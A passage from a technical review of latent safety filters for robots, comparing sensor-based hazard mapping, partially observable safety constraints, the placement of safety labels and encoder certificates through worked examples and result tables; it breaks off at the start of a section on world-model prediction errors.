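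Training also required a margin function for every sentence, which the simulator supplied from exact distances. Of eleven vision-language models tested as a replacement for the simulator, on 250 images with failures and 250 without, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was the most accurate. It recognised 95% of the harmless images but only 56% of the failures, so it would leave many spills and toppled objects outside the failure set.

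### Sensors that watch the corridor ahead

With AnySafe, someone has to know about a hazard to photograph it. *Seeing Danger Before Moving* (Ingle and Kim, 2026) considers a rover in a building where fire, flooding or unstable ground may appear around the next corner. Its system, EnvGuard, gets all its hazard information from cameras and sensors fixed in the building. The rover uses its own sensors only to locate itself and control its movement.

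EnvGuard divides the floor plan into a grid and estimates for each cell the probability that it is unsafe. A network combines camera features with seven sensor readings (smoke, temperature, flame, water, gas, vibration and tilt) from the last five time steps. Ingle and Kim trained it on labelled examples of hazards. EnvGuard therefore detects where and when a hazard occurs, but it would probably miss a kind of hazard that neither the labels nor the sensors cover.

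#### From noisy readings to a belief

A puff of smoke can make the network's estimate jump, and a planner that reacted to each jump would keep changing its route. EnvGuard therefore maintains a belief b for each cell, which it updates in two steps. The first assumes that an unsafe cell stays unsafe with probability 0.95 and that a safe cell becomes unsafe with probability 0.05:

b̄ = 0.95 · b + 0.05 · (1 − b)

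The second combines this prediction with the network's new estimate y:

b_new = y · b̄ / ( y · b̄ + (1 − y) · (1 − b̄) )

Suppose the belief for a cell is 0.05 and the network then outputs 0.9. The prediction step raises the belief to 0.095, and the update raises it to 0.0855 / (0.0855 + 0.0905) = 0.49. If the next output is also 0.9, the belief rises to 0.90. If the next output is 0.1, because the smoke was only a puff, the belief falls to 0.10.

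In a test with real sensor noise, this filtering reduced the mean squared error from 0.187 to 0.032 and the false alarm rate from 0.21 to 0.05. It also increased the delay in detecting a hazard from 0.3 to 1.1 seconds.

The two probabilities have a side effect in places that no sensor observes. EnvGuard relies mainly on the prediction step there, and that step on its own moves every belief towards 0.5. A cell believed to be perfectly safe would pass the system's warning threshold of 0.33 after 11 updates, or about a second at the reported rate of 10 per second. This makes the planner treat unobserved corridors as possibly dangerous, which seems sensible, but the estimated danger of a known fire would also gradually fall while it was out of sensor range. Ingle and Kim chose both probabilities from domain knowledge and note that the system doesn't learn them during operation.

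#### Danger as extra distance

A standard navigation planner searches a cost map for the cheapest route. EnvGuard adds a term to the cost of each cell:

total cost = map cost + λ · [ −log(1 − b + ε) ]

The weight λ determines how much danger counts compared with distance, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Ignoring ε, a belief of 0.02 adds 0.02λ, a belief of 0.3 adds 0.36λ and a belief of 0.9 adds 2.3λ. If the cells were independent, the sum of these terms along a route would be −λ times the logarithm of the probability that every cell on it is safe. Neighbouring cells in a flooded corridor are far from independent, so the sum exaggerates the risk of crossing one large puddle.

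The planner looks for a new route whenever the belief about any part of the current route changes by more than a set amount. The belief covers which places are dangerous now, but not the rover's speed or brakes. EnvGuard gives the rover time to react by using sensors ahead of it, whereas a safety value does so by predicting which states the robot can still escape from.

### Three corridors

Ingle and Kim built an indoor course with three corridors of similar shape between the same start and goal. During a run, they could switch on hazards such as water, heat, vibration and unstable ground in each corridor, always ahead of the rover and out of view of its own sensors. In one illustrated run, the rover set off along Path B, where water soon raised the estimated risk. It switched to Path C when the belief passed the warning threshold, and replanned again as the hazards spread. Over repeated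 runs, the belief passed that threshold an average of 4.2 seconds before the rover would have touched the hazard. Going from sensor readings to a new plan took about a tenth of a second.

The researchers compared four planners. The one labelled "unfiltered cost" puts the network's raw estimates into the cost map.

| Planner | Success rate | Time exposed to hazards | New plans per run |
|---|---|---|---|
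| Ignores hazards | 82% | 42.5 s | 0.4 |
| Replans at a threshold | 88% | 28.3 s | 4.7 |
| Unfiltered cost | 90% | 19.8 s | 3.9 |
| EnvGuard | 95% | 12.8 s | 2.1 |

EnvGuard reduced exposure by 29.7 seconds compared with the planner that ignores hazards. Adding raw risk estimates to the cost map accounted for 22.7 seconds of that, or about three quarters. Filtering the estimates accounted for the rest and nearly halved the number of new plans. The paper gives no route lengths, so these results don't show how much farther the rover drove to avoid the hazards.

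The system also depends on the building's sensors, which Ingle and Kim assume are calibrated, have sufficient coverage, and connect reliably to the rover. They don't model people or other robots moving around.

### Ten metres or thirteen

Suppose a rover can take a 10 m route with a risk of 0.3 or a 13 m route with a risk of 0.02. If the planner adds the risk times a weight λ to the distance, the totals are 10 + 0.3λ and 13 + 0.02λ, and it picks the route with the lower total. At λ = 5 m per unit of risk, the totals are 11.5 and 13.1, so it picks the short route. At λ = 20 m, they are 16 and 13.4, so it picks the long one. The choice changes at λ = 3 / 0.28, or about 10.7 m. EnvGuard's logarithm makes the larger risk count for more, so if each route were a single cell, its planner would switch at about 8.9 m. At λ = 9.5 m, the simple sum would select the short route and EnvGuard's formula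 would select the long one.

However heavily risk is weighted, a long enough detour makes the planner choose the riskier route. At 20 m per unit of risk, the rover takes the safe route under the simple formula when that route is 13 m long. If a closed door lengthens it to 17 m, the rover goes back to the corridor, where the risk is still 0.3. EnvGuard's penalty rises steeply as the belief that a cell is dangerous approaches 1, but ε keeps it finite. If ε were 0.001, the penalty for a cell that was certain to be dangerous would be 6.9λ, and the planner would still cross that cell if avoiding it added more than 6.9λ to the route.

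A filter with a risk limit of 0.1 would reject the 10 m route whether the alternative was 13 m or 100 m long. Distance matters only among the routes that pass, so the planner could choose a shorter route with a risk of 0.09 over a longer one with a risk of 0.02. If both routes exceed the limit, a penalty still selects one of them, while a filter leaves the rover where it is. In a building that is filling with smoke, standing still may be the most dangerous choice.

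## A hazard the camera cannot see

EnvGuard takes some readings from the building's heat and smoke sensors, but many robots have only colour cameras, and a pan at 75°C can look much the same as one at 70°C. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) examined how latent safety filters perform in such cases. For the heating tests, they built the filters as Nakamura and colleagues had for the bag of sweets, learning a margin function from labelled images and training a backup policy on a world model's predictions. With colour images alone, the backup policy tended to leave the robot where it was while the temperature rose.

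### A vehicle that stays on the hot plate

The simplest test used a simulated vehicle on a flat surface with a round hot region, the "hot plate". The vehicle's heat, a number from 0 to 1, rises while the vehicle is on the plate and falls twice as fast once it leaves. Heat above 0.8 counts as a failure. A vehicle at rest in the centre needs about 15 control steps at full acceleration to get off the plate, so one that starts cool has time to escape.

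The researchers recorded each run in both infrared and colour. The vehicle gets brighter in infrared as it heats up, but in colour it looks the same at any temperature while it is on the plate. If it has overheated, it looks burnt as soon as it leaves the plate and stays that way after cooling down. They trained one world model on the colour images and another on both kinds, each using 4,000 runs with random controls.

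In the test, the vehicle started on the plate, cool and at rest. The filter with infrared images accelerated the vehicle off the plate in time, while the colour-only filter kept it there until it overheated. Kim and colleagues conclude that the backup policy had learned to avoid seeing the failure instead of avoiding it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the safety Bellman equation can produce this behaviour. Suppose the margin is 0.5 for every image of a vehicle on the plate, because the images don't distinguish hot vehicles from cool ones. Off the plate, the margin is 0.5 for a clean vehicle and −0.5 for a burnt one. If 30% of the vehicles that leave are burnt, the expected margin after leaving is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.2. Staying keeps the margin at 0.5, so the backup policy stays. The model correctly predicts that some vehicles will look burnt after leaving, but the latent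 doesn't encode that they overheated on the plate.

A world model with memory could in principle estimate heat from the time spent on the plate. But the researchers trained the filter on imagined sequences that each began with only five recorded frames, and the recorded runs started at random heat levels. Five frames from the middle of a run therefore give little information about how hot the vehicle already is.

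### Lifting a pan of wax

For the hardware test, a Franka Research 3 arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. An infrared camera on the wrist covered temperatures from 57 to 77°C. The researchers labelled an image as a failure when the wax's average infrared brightness exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to 72°C. By then, part of the wax had often visibly melted in the colour images. The training data were 180 remote-controlled lifts in which the arm could move only up and down.

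During the test, the task policy held the pan on the plate. The filter had to take over at some point, and its backup policy then had to lift the pan. Each of three filters ran 20 times with a threshold of 0.3. The third filter received only colour images when running, but its world model had also learned to reconstruct infrared images during training.

| Images in training | Images in use | Pan lifted | Infrared brightness at takeover |
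|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 15% | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 100% | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour | 100% | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

With 20 runs per filter, the 95% confidence intervals are 4% to 39% for the first filter and 80% to 100% for the other two, so the difference is clear despite the small sample.

The colour-only filter took over at an average brightness of 0.587, well below the limit of 0.75, but in 17 of 20 runs the backup policy then left the pan on the plate. The filter's failures were therefore not all due to reacting too late.

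### Why the backup policy did not lift

A latent can be fairly good for recognising failures and still be bad for choosing actions. In the vehicle test, the colour-only latent classified the current state as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 0.914. This score covers all recorded states, presumably including many where the vehicle was off the plate and its colour image showed whether it had burnt. The score also does not measure how useful the latent is for choosing actions. A backup policy has to compare the outcomes of staying and leaving, so it depends on the world model's predictions.

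To test these predictions for the wax, Kim and colleagues gave each world model three frames of a recording and the actions that followed, then compared its predictions over 16 steps with what had happened. In one recording, the arm lifted the pan safely. The colour-only model predicted the visual change but classified the outcome as a failure. A policy that learns from such predictions has no incentive to lift the pan. The model with infrared input classified the same lift as safe.

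The same error was common across the test data. In 14.9% of cases, the colour-only model predicted a failure that didn't occur, and in 1.8% it missed a real one. With infrared input, those rates were 0.4% and 2.0%. False alarms by the colour-only model made up 90% of the cases where the two models disagreed.

The F1 score for these predictions was 0.899 for the colour-only model and 0.986 with infrared input added. This understates the difference, because the score was calculated with safe outcomes as the positive class, and about 90% of outcomes were safe. A model that called every outcome safe would score about 0.95, more than the colour-only model, while missing every unsafe outcome.

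### Infrared images for training only

The third filter shows that a robot can benefit from a sensor used only during training. Its encoder received only colour images, but during training a decoder had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image from the latent. Errors in the infrared reconstruction added to the training loss, which encouraged the world model to represent how the arm's actions change the wax's temperature. The colour-only model also got some temperature information, because its failure labels came from the infrared camera. But those labels record only whether the wax is above or below 72°C, while infrared images also show whether it is warming or cooling.

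This helped with the choice of action but not with its timing. Suppose two pans look identical, but one is at 65°C and the other at 71°C. Over the next few seconds, a pan left on the plate will warm by 2°C, and a lifted pan will cool by 2°C. Lifting gives the lower temperature for both pans, so a model can rank the two actions correctly without telling the pans apart. But only the hotter pan needs lifting now, and the colour image doesn't show which one that is.

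The temperatures at takeover fit this explanation. If brightness rises evenly with temperature across the camera's range, the filter that saw infrared images took over at about 71 ± 1.5°C, and the filter that saw them only in training at about 67 ± 4°C. The project page for the paper's first version, *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), states that this training makes the latent encode safety-relevant quantities and estimate them from colour images. The later results support a weaker claim, that the model predicts the effects of actions better. Even that claim rests mainly on the lifts, because the model's F1 score of 0.943 for predicted outcomes is no better than the score for calling everything safe. Kim and colleagues also note that they can't tell whether the improvement came from a better latent or from better predictions of how it changes.

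A lift rate of 100% is also easier to reach than it sounds, because an arm with no sensors could achieve it by lifting the pan immediately. The task policy never did anything useful that an early lift could interrupt. In a kitchen, a filter that takes over at such variable temperatures would often remove food from the heat too soon. The researchers saved several versions of each filter during training and reported the best one, so a single training run might do worse.

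The experiment also did not test any of the five kinds of change from the first section. The arm, the hot plate and the up-and-down movement were the same in training and in use. The model would presumably have to relearn whatever link it found between the look of the wax and its temperature if the wax melted at a different temperature.

*PIGDreamer* (Huang, 2025) uses extra information during training in another way. It aligns the robot's latent representation with that information and uses an asymmetric actor-critic, in which the critic can receive information that the policy lacks. According to the paper, agents with partial observations trained this way were safer and better at their tasks than agents trained with existing safe reinforcement learning methods.

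### Mutual information as a test of observability

It would be useful to know before training a filter whether a camera can reveal the hazard at all. Kim and colleagues propose measuring the mutual information between an observation X and its safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, or its uncertainty before anyone sees the image. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing the difference, H(Y) − H(Y | X), by H(Y) gives a normalised score, which is 0 if the image contains no information about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label.

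In an invented example, the wax is overheated in 20 of 100 images of a pan. If a share p of the images is unsafe, the uncertainty about whether an image is unsafe, measured as entropy, is −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p), or 0.72 bits for p = 0.2. The wax is visibly melted in ten images, eight of which are overheated. It looks solid in the other 90, but 12 of those are overheated too. The remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits for an image with melted wax and 0.57 bits for one with solid-looking wax, or 0.58 bits on average. Looking at the image therefore removes 0.14 bits, 19% of the original uncertainty.

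A classifier that equates melting with overheating would be right for 86 of these 100 images, but it would miss 12 of the 20 overheated pans. Calling every pan safe would already be right for 80 images.

With real images, nobody knows the exact probability of overheating given the picture. The researchers therefore train a linear probe on the encoder's output to estimate this probability, Q(Y | X), and adjust its confidence on separate data. They then use a lower bound:

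I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) − E[ −log₂ Q(Y | X) ]

The last term is the cross-entropy, which is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. Apart from sampling error, it can't be smaller than H(Y | X), so a poor probe can only lower the estimate. In the example, a probe that outputs a 50% risk for melted wax and 20% for solid wax has a cross-entropy of 0.63 bits, which lowers the estimated information from 0.14 to 0.09 bits.

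The table compares this measure with accuracy and balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on safe images and accuracy on unsafe images.

| Test and images | Normalised mutual information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, colour | 0.182 | 0.864 | 0.738 |
| Vehicle, infrared | 0.909 | 0.982 | 0.966 |
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |

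Plain accuracy obscures the problem because 0.870 for the wax seems acceptable beside 0.969. Kim and colleagues argue that mutual information separates the two cameras more sharply than plain or balanced accuracy does. For balanced accuracy, this is partly because guessing already scores 0.5. If the scale were changed so that guessing scored 0 and perfection scored 1, balanced accuracy for the wax would be 0.25 with colour and 0.97 with infrared, a wider gap than in mutual information. For the vehicle, mutual information would still show the wider gap. Reporting balanced accuracy would have revealed much of the problem in the wax test.

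A low score doesn't prove that the image lacks the information, because the encoder may have dropped it or the linear probe may have been too simple to find it. The wax estimate is also based on little data, since the probe had only 40 recordings and the final evaluation used four of them. And the score doesn't predict how a filter will behave. The encoder trained with infrared reconstruction scored only 0.15, slightly below the colour-only encoder, yet its filter lifted the pan every time.

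The test also needs safety labels, which for the wax came from an infrared camera. It is therefore useful mainly to a designer who has already measured a hazard and wants to know whether a cheaper sensor would be enough. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they chose settings where they could control what the sensors revealed, and that missing safety information will be harder to identify in more complex environments.

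### Rice in an opaque bottle

A camera may also show a failure clearly, but only after it has happened. In a second hardware test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. More than five visible grains outside the bottle counted as a spill. The normalised mutual information between the colour image and this label was 0.962, so the camera was almost ideal by that measure. But it could not show beforehand whether the bottle contained rice, much as the cameras in the earlier test could not show where the sweets lay inside the bag.

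Kim and colleagues trained one world model on colour images and another on colour images and readings from a touch sensor on the gripper's finger, with 650 recordings in total. They then had a policy tilt a full bottle 50 times and recorded the spill probability each model predicted for the actions that caused the spill. The colour-only model predicted a probability below 20% in more than half of the cases, while the model with touch did so only once. The touch sensor's own score for recognising a current spill was just 0.221, so a designer who chose sensors by this score alone might have left out the one that helped most.

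The researchers left the colour-only model unchanged and used conformal calibration to compensate for its underestimates of spill risk. They used the 50 spills to set a threshold, aiming to accept at most 12% of the action series that lead to a spill. The robot would carry out a series only if its predicted probability of a spill was below the threshold, and would otherwise stop moving. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch but only 0.02 for the colour-only model, because the colour-only model's predicted probabilities for real spills were so low.

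| Bottle | Poured, colour only | Poured, colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full (should not pour) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty (may pour) | 18% | 60% |

Each percentage covers 50 runs. Calibration brought both controllers close to the intended error rate with the full bottle. With the empty bottle, the colour-only controller stopped 82% of the harmless pours, compared with 40% for the controller with touch. The colour-only controller poured at almost the same rate whether the bottle was full or empty. It had become safer by stopping nearly every pour, and no threshold would have let it distinguish the two bottles.

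## Where to put the safety labels: three designs compared in a maze

In the heating tests of Kim and colleagues, the colour camera did not record the temperature. A filter can also miss a hazard that is visible in the image, because the encoder leaves it out of the latent. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues studied this problem with a block in a maze. They compared three ways of using safety labels, the records of which actions led to harm, and found that a separate encoder trained only on those labels worked best.

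### Three places for the labels

In the first design, the researchers train the world model without safety labels, freeze it, and then train a classifier on its latent. The projector in *AnySafe* also works on a frozen latent, and *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) uses classifiers on the latent to represent its planner's constraints. This design leaves the planner unchanged, but the classifier can use only the information that the encoder kept in the latent.

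The second design trains the world model itself on the labels. An extra output predicts danger from the latent, and errors in this output also change the encoder. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) trains a world model to reconstruct images, rewards and costs from the same latent. One version samples action sequences in the world model, keeps those with a predicted cost below a limit, and favours those with the highest predicted reward. If too few sequences meet the limit, it favours those with the lowest cost. Another version trains a policy on imagined sequences with a Lagrangian penalty. Across five camera-based tasks, that version had 94.3% lower costs than LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, at a similar reward. The researchers trained on each task separately, so these results don't show whether what the model learned about danger transfers to new tasks. *VLM-SAFE* (2025)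 adds cost and safety predictors to a similar world model for driving.

In the third design, the world model again stays unchanged, and a second encoder learns from the safety labels alone. The planner proposes an action using the world model's latent, and the filter checks the action using the second encoder's latent. Mootz and colleagues give as examples the steps-to-cost model of Mani and colleagues and filters built on pre-trained vision models.

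### Counting the safe actions that look like hazards

If a safe action and a hazard look alike in the latent, a filter that refuses the hazard has to refuse the safe action too. To measure how often this happens, Mootz and colleagues needed a definition of "alike", because two recorded images almost never produce exactly the same latent. They divided the latents into 100 clusters and the actions into 9 bins, which gives 900 combinations, or cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard. (A transition is one recorded action together with the state it started from.)

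Suppose there are only three cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 8 |

Cells B and C contain hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 20) / 100 = 0.5. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazard must refuse all of B and C, including their 50 safe transitions. It can accept all of A, so the minimum share of safe transitions it must refuse is exactly half.

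The general proof is similar. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. If bⱼ is at least 1, accepting the cell would mean accepting a hazard, so the filter must refuse the whole cell, including its aⱼ safe transitions. The overlap is the sum of aⱼ over all such cells, divided by the total number of safe transitions, so the filter refuses at least that share of the safe transitions. A filter that refuses these cells and no others reaches this minimum.

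The bound assumes that the filter must refuse every hazard. In the example, a filter that accepted cell B would miss two of the ten hazards but refuse only 20% of the safe transitions. The overlap depends on the size of the cells. It would be 1 with a single cell for all the data and 0 with a separate cell for every transition, so it is comparable only between latents at the same resolution. A trained classifier can separate transitions within a cell, so a deployed filter could refuse a smaller share of safe transitions than the overlap.

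### A ball, a block and three filters

In a simulated U-shaped maze with seven free cells, a planner pushed a ball towards a goal. Each episode had a block in one of the seven cells. The encoders received two camera images of 64 by 64 pixels and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images showed the block. Each action was a series of five pushes. If the filter refused an action, the ball braked instead.

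The researchers trained the same small classifier on each latent and calibrated all three filters to accept at most 2% of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair have the same ball, motion and action, but the block is in a different place, which makes the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the action only in the hazardous scene.

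| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Scene pairs separated | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a frozen world model | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 0% | 39% |
| Labels in the world model's training | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 10% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 86% | 72% |

The separate encoder had by far the lowest overlap and the least cautious filter. Overlap did not predict the smaller difference between the other two designs. Joint training lowered overlap slightly, but its filter refused slightly more, by an amount well within the variation between calibration samples.

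The researchers measured the overlap on the same data that had trained the encoders, which could understate it for an encoder trained on the labels. But a filter with one decision per cell, built from the separate encoder's training data, refused 42% to 44% of safe actions on new data and accepted just over 1% of the hazards, so memorised labels can't explain most of that encoder's advantage. Finer cells lowered the overlap of all three designs but left their order unchanged. With 200 clusters instead of 100, the overlap was about 0.85 for the frozen model, 0.80 for joint training and 0.37 for the separate encoder.

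### Why the world model lost the block

The frozen model's latent was almost identical for the two scenes in each pair. Its filter rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it accepted a hazardous action in about a fifth of the pairs.

A likely explanation is the way the world model learns. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) designed the model to predict the next latent instead of the next image. They showed that this kind of training can discard information a controller needs, such as which way a pole is falling. To prevent this, they also trained the model to reconstruct a series of actions from the first and last latents. For linear systems, they proved that an encoder that allows perfect reconstruction keeps every direction in which actions can move the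 state. With this addition, a simple feedback controller's success rate over ten trials of balancing a simulated pole rose from 0% to 100%.

The ball's position and velocity depend on the actions, but no action moves the block, so the reconstruction loss does little to make the encoder keep information about the block. That information should help with prediction because the block changes the ball's path when they collide, but this was evidently not enough for the encoder to keep it.

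An earlier layer of the encoder might still have represented the block. The encoder is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and produces a vector for each patch and a summary vector for the whole image. The maze latent came from the summary vector. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) also freezes a world model, but it decodes a map of unsafe areas from the patch vectors and checks predicted movements against that map. In simulated parking with a tractor and trailer, this check raised success from 60.4% to 82.3% and reduced constraint violations from 34.4% to zero. These results don't isolate the benefit of the patch vectors, but they suggest that a frozen world model can supply usable information about obstacles.

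### How 2% can hide 15%

The filter on the frozen world model accepted 1.8% of all hazards, as intended, but 15.3% of the hazards that existed only because of the block. It accepted 11.6% of these block hazards with joint training and 2.9% with the separate encoder.

Both rates can be true because most hazards were collisions with the maze walls, where good performance offsets poor performance on the block. The walls are always in the same place, so the ball's position and velocity are enough to avoid them. For example, if a filter accepted 3 of 900 wall hazards and 15 of 100 block hazards, it would miss 18 of 1,000 hazards overall, or 1.8%. The measured rates imply that the block caused at most roughly 12% of hazards.

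In a maze where blocks caused half of the hazards, the same filter would miss about 7.7% of all hazards, and the conformal bound would no longer apply. A designer could calibrate on block hazards alone, but the frozen latent doesn't show where the block is, so to catch those hazards the filter would have to refuse many actions that are dangerous only when the block is in the way.

### Goals reached and walls touched

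The researchers then ran the planner 150 times with each filter. The table gives contacts as a share of all runs. The other two columns cover only the 109 runs in which the block did not separate the start from the goal. A run counts as stopped if the ball reached neither the goal nor an obstacle within 60 actions.

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
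| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state (reference) | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Frozen world model | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Joint training | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer collisions. But it touched the walls more often than with any other filter. Part of the reason may be that the other two designs stopped the ball in most runs, and a stopped ball can't hit anything. It would be fairer to make the separate encoder's filter stricter until all three designs had the same contact rate, and then compare how many goals each reached.

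As the first section explained, the 2% bound doesn't cover whole runs or a planner's proposals. In these runs, the separate encoder also used a different classifier, trained together with it. On the recorded data, that classifier was slightly worse than the one in the first comparison, refusing 19% of safe actions and separating 79% of scene pairs.

### How much of the advantage comes from the design

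The designs differed in more than where the labels went. The world model used a vision transformer with a latent of 192 numbers, while the separate encoder was a convolutional network with a latent of 20. Four of those 20 numbers were the ball's position and velocity, passed on unchanged. The separate encoder also learned to predict the braking time, and it had three training runs, while the other designs had one each.

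Two reference filters show that the input's form matters as well as its content. The table gives the share of safe actions refused at four permitted error levels.

| Input to the classifier | 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's position and velocity | 84% | 56% | 20% | 8% |
| Full state, including the block | 60% | 26% | 9% | 5% |
| Frozen world model | 67% | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| Joint training | 64% | 32% | 11% | 4% |
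| Separate encoder | 28% | 16% | 7% | 4% |

The full state contains everything the filter needs, yet at the 2% level its classifier refused 26% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the separate encoder. The separate encoder can't contain more relevant information than the full state, so it must have arranged that information in a way that made actions easier to classify. An easier arrangement probably also explains why the frozen latent, which hardly represents the block, did much better than position and velocity alone. The evidence that the separate encoder kept information about the block therefore comes more from the scene pairs than from the refusal rates.

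The advantage disappears when the permitted error is 20%. If the block causes at most about 12% of hazards, a filter can miss all of them and still stay within that limit, so it no longer needs to detect the block. The choice of encoder matters most when the permitted error is small.

The weak result for joint training is the hardest to generalise. Mootz and colleagues tried only one setting, with a weight of one on the label loss. Their world model didn't reconstruct images, but the one in *SafeDreamer* did. Huang and colleagues found that the reconstruction loss and the size of the latent greatly affected how far costs fell. A reconstruction loss directly penalises an encoder for discarding information about a visible obstacle. All the maze results come from one environment and one world model, with no change of task, appearance or dynamics between training and testing.

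### Pre-trained vision models as safety encoders

Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from other tasks in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*. They built safety filters on five networks pretrained on large image or video collections. In some versions they froze the network, so the filter and the world model shared a latent, as in the first design. In others they fine-tuned the network while learning the safety value. The fine-tuned network became a separate encoder, because the world model had learned from the original latents and could not predict the new ones.

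Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. The table shows the results for DINOv2's summary vector, the most consistent of the five, next to those for a network trained from scratch on the safety task. Each cell gives the average number of steps per run spent in a failure state, then the share of runs that completed the task.

| Simulated task | No filter | Frozen | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
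|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid puts an apple in a bowl | 4.98 / 36% | 1.28 / 34% | 0.42 / 44% | 2.82 / 2% |
| Car steers past two obstacles | 8.18 / 98% | 4.96 / 98% | 0.60 / 98% | 5.96 / 98% |
| Car drives among hazard zones | 61.06 / 100% | 48.62 / 44% | 30.68 / 26% | 36.04 / 28% |

These results support fine-tuning a separate encoder on the safety task, and they suggest that starting from a pre-trained network is better than training from scratch. They don't support the idea that a separate encoder always makes a filter less cautious, because among the hazard zones, fine-tuning reduced violations by more than a third but the success rate fell from 44% to 26%. The researchers did not calibrate the filters to the same error level, so some of that drop may come from stricter filtering.

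Tabbara and colleagues kept more of the image by joining all of DINOv2's patch vectors into one long latent. The filter then had more violations than with the summary vector in all three tasks, whether DINOv2 was frozen or fine-tuned. They suspect that the larger latent diluted the safety-relevant information and made the safety value harder to learn. The long latent was still among the best for recognising present failures in several tasks, so detecting failures well didn't guarantee a good filter.

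### When a certificate survives a lossy encoder

The overlap counts recorded outcomes. A stronger claim would be a certificate, which is a proof in latent space that also holds for the physical system. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) works out when this is possible for an encoder that loses information. Let h(x) be the true safety of state x, negative when the state is unsafe, and let φ(z) be a function of its latent z. φ is a certificate if φ(z) never exceeds h(x) for any state x the system can reach.

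One of their examples has a state with two coordinates, and the encoder keeps only the first. True safety is h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5·x₂. The visible coordinate x₁ stays at 0.5, while the hidden coordinate x₂ starts at no more than 0.8 and changes at a rate of 0.5 − a·x₂. The latent function φ = 1 − x₁ is therefore always 0.5, regardless of x₂.

If a is 0.8, x₂ never rises above 0.8, so true safety never falls below 1 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The value of 0.5 is too high by at most 0.4, and a designer can subtract that amount. At a = 0.5, x₂ approaches 1 and true safety approaches zero. If a is zero or negative, x₂ can grow and true safety can fall without limit, so no function of the latent can be a certificate. The latent model still predicts x₁ perfectly in this case, so checking its predictions does not reveal the problem.

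The researchers call the 0.4 in this example the fiber defect. A fiber is the set of reachable states that share a latent, and the defect D is the furthest that true safety can drop below its value at a chosen reference state on the fiber. If φ doesn't overstate safety at the reference states, and the filter enforces a control barrier condition on φ, then a system that starts with φ at or above −Lγ/α satisfies

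h ≥ −(L·γ/α + D)

at all later times, with D taken at its largest value over all fibers. Here γ is the error of the latent model, L is the steepest slope of φ, and α sets how quickly the filter lets the system approach the unsafe set. The right-hand side is negative or zero, so the designer generally has to build an extra margin into the filter to keep h from becoming negative.

An encoder can discard information that matters for safety, as in a simulation of a cart balancing a pole on a 4 m track. If the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity, two runs with the cart in different places can have identical latents. In one such pair, one cart ran off the track after 1.8 seconds and the other ran off the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. The cart's position did not affect the pole's motion, so dropping it did not make the model's predictions worse.

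The researchers then trained 60 small encoders for this system, half of them with an extra loss that required the cart's position to be readable from the latent. This loss reduced the median estimated defect from 0.803 to 0.032. The bound left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the extra loss and for none of the 29 valid ones without it. The latent model's error did not reflect this difference, and was on average slightly larger with the extra loss. The filter's settings also mattered, and with α = 1 instead of 4, only 3 of the 30 encoders with the extra loss had a usable bound.

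These encoders received the true physical state instead of images, and the researchers estimated the defect from samples, so the results don't certify any of the encoders. In the maze, where the only labels are safe and hazardous, the defect reaches its maximum as soon as one fiber contains both, so it can't rank the three designs. The overlap can rank them because it counts how many safe transitions are affected.

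The cart experiment also gives a reason not to abandon joint training. Adding a safety signal to the encoder's training worked well there, but that signal was the cart's exact position, with a weight of ten. In the maze, the signal was only whether an action had been a hazard, with a weight of one. Training the maze's world model to output the block's position would show whether the design failed or the labels contained too little information.

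## When the robot's predictions are wrong

A latent safety filter can fail even if its encoder keeps all the information relevant to safety. The filter learns its safety value from a world model's predictions, so errors in the predictions become errors in the value. This is probably why the filter trained on bags of Skittles let M&M's spill. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) examines the problem with a simulated car that drives faster than its world model predicts.

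### A car on a slippery patch

The researchers trained the world model on 1,500 recordings of a car driving at its normal speed among obstacles. For the test, they added a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast.

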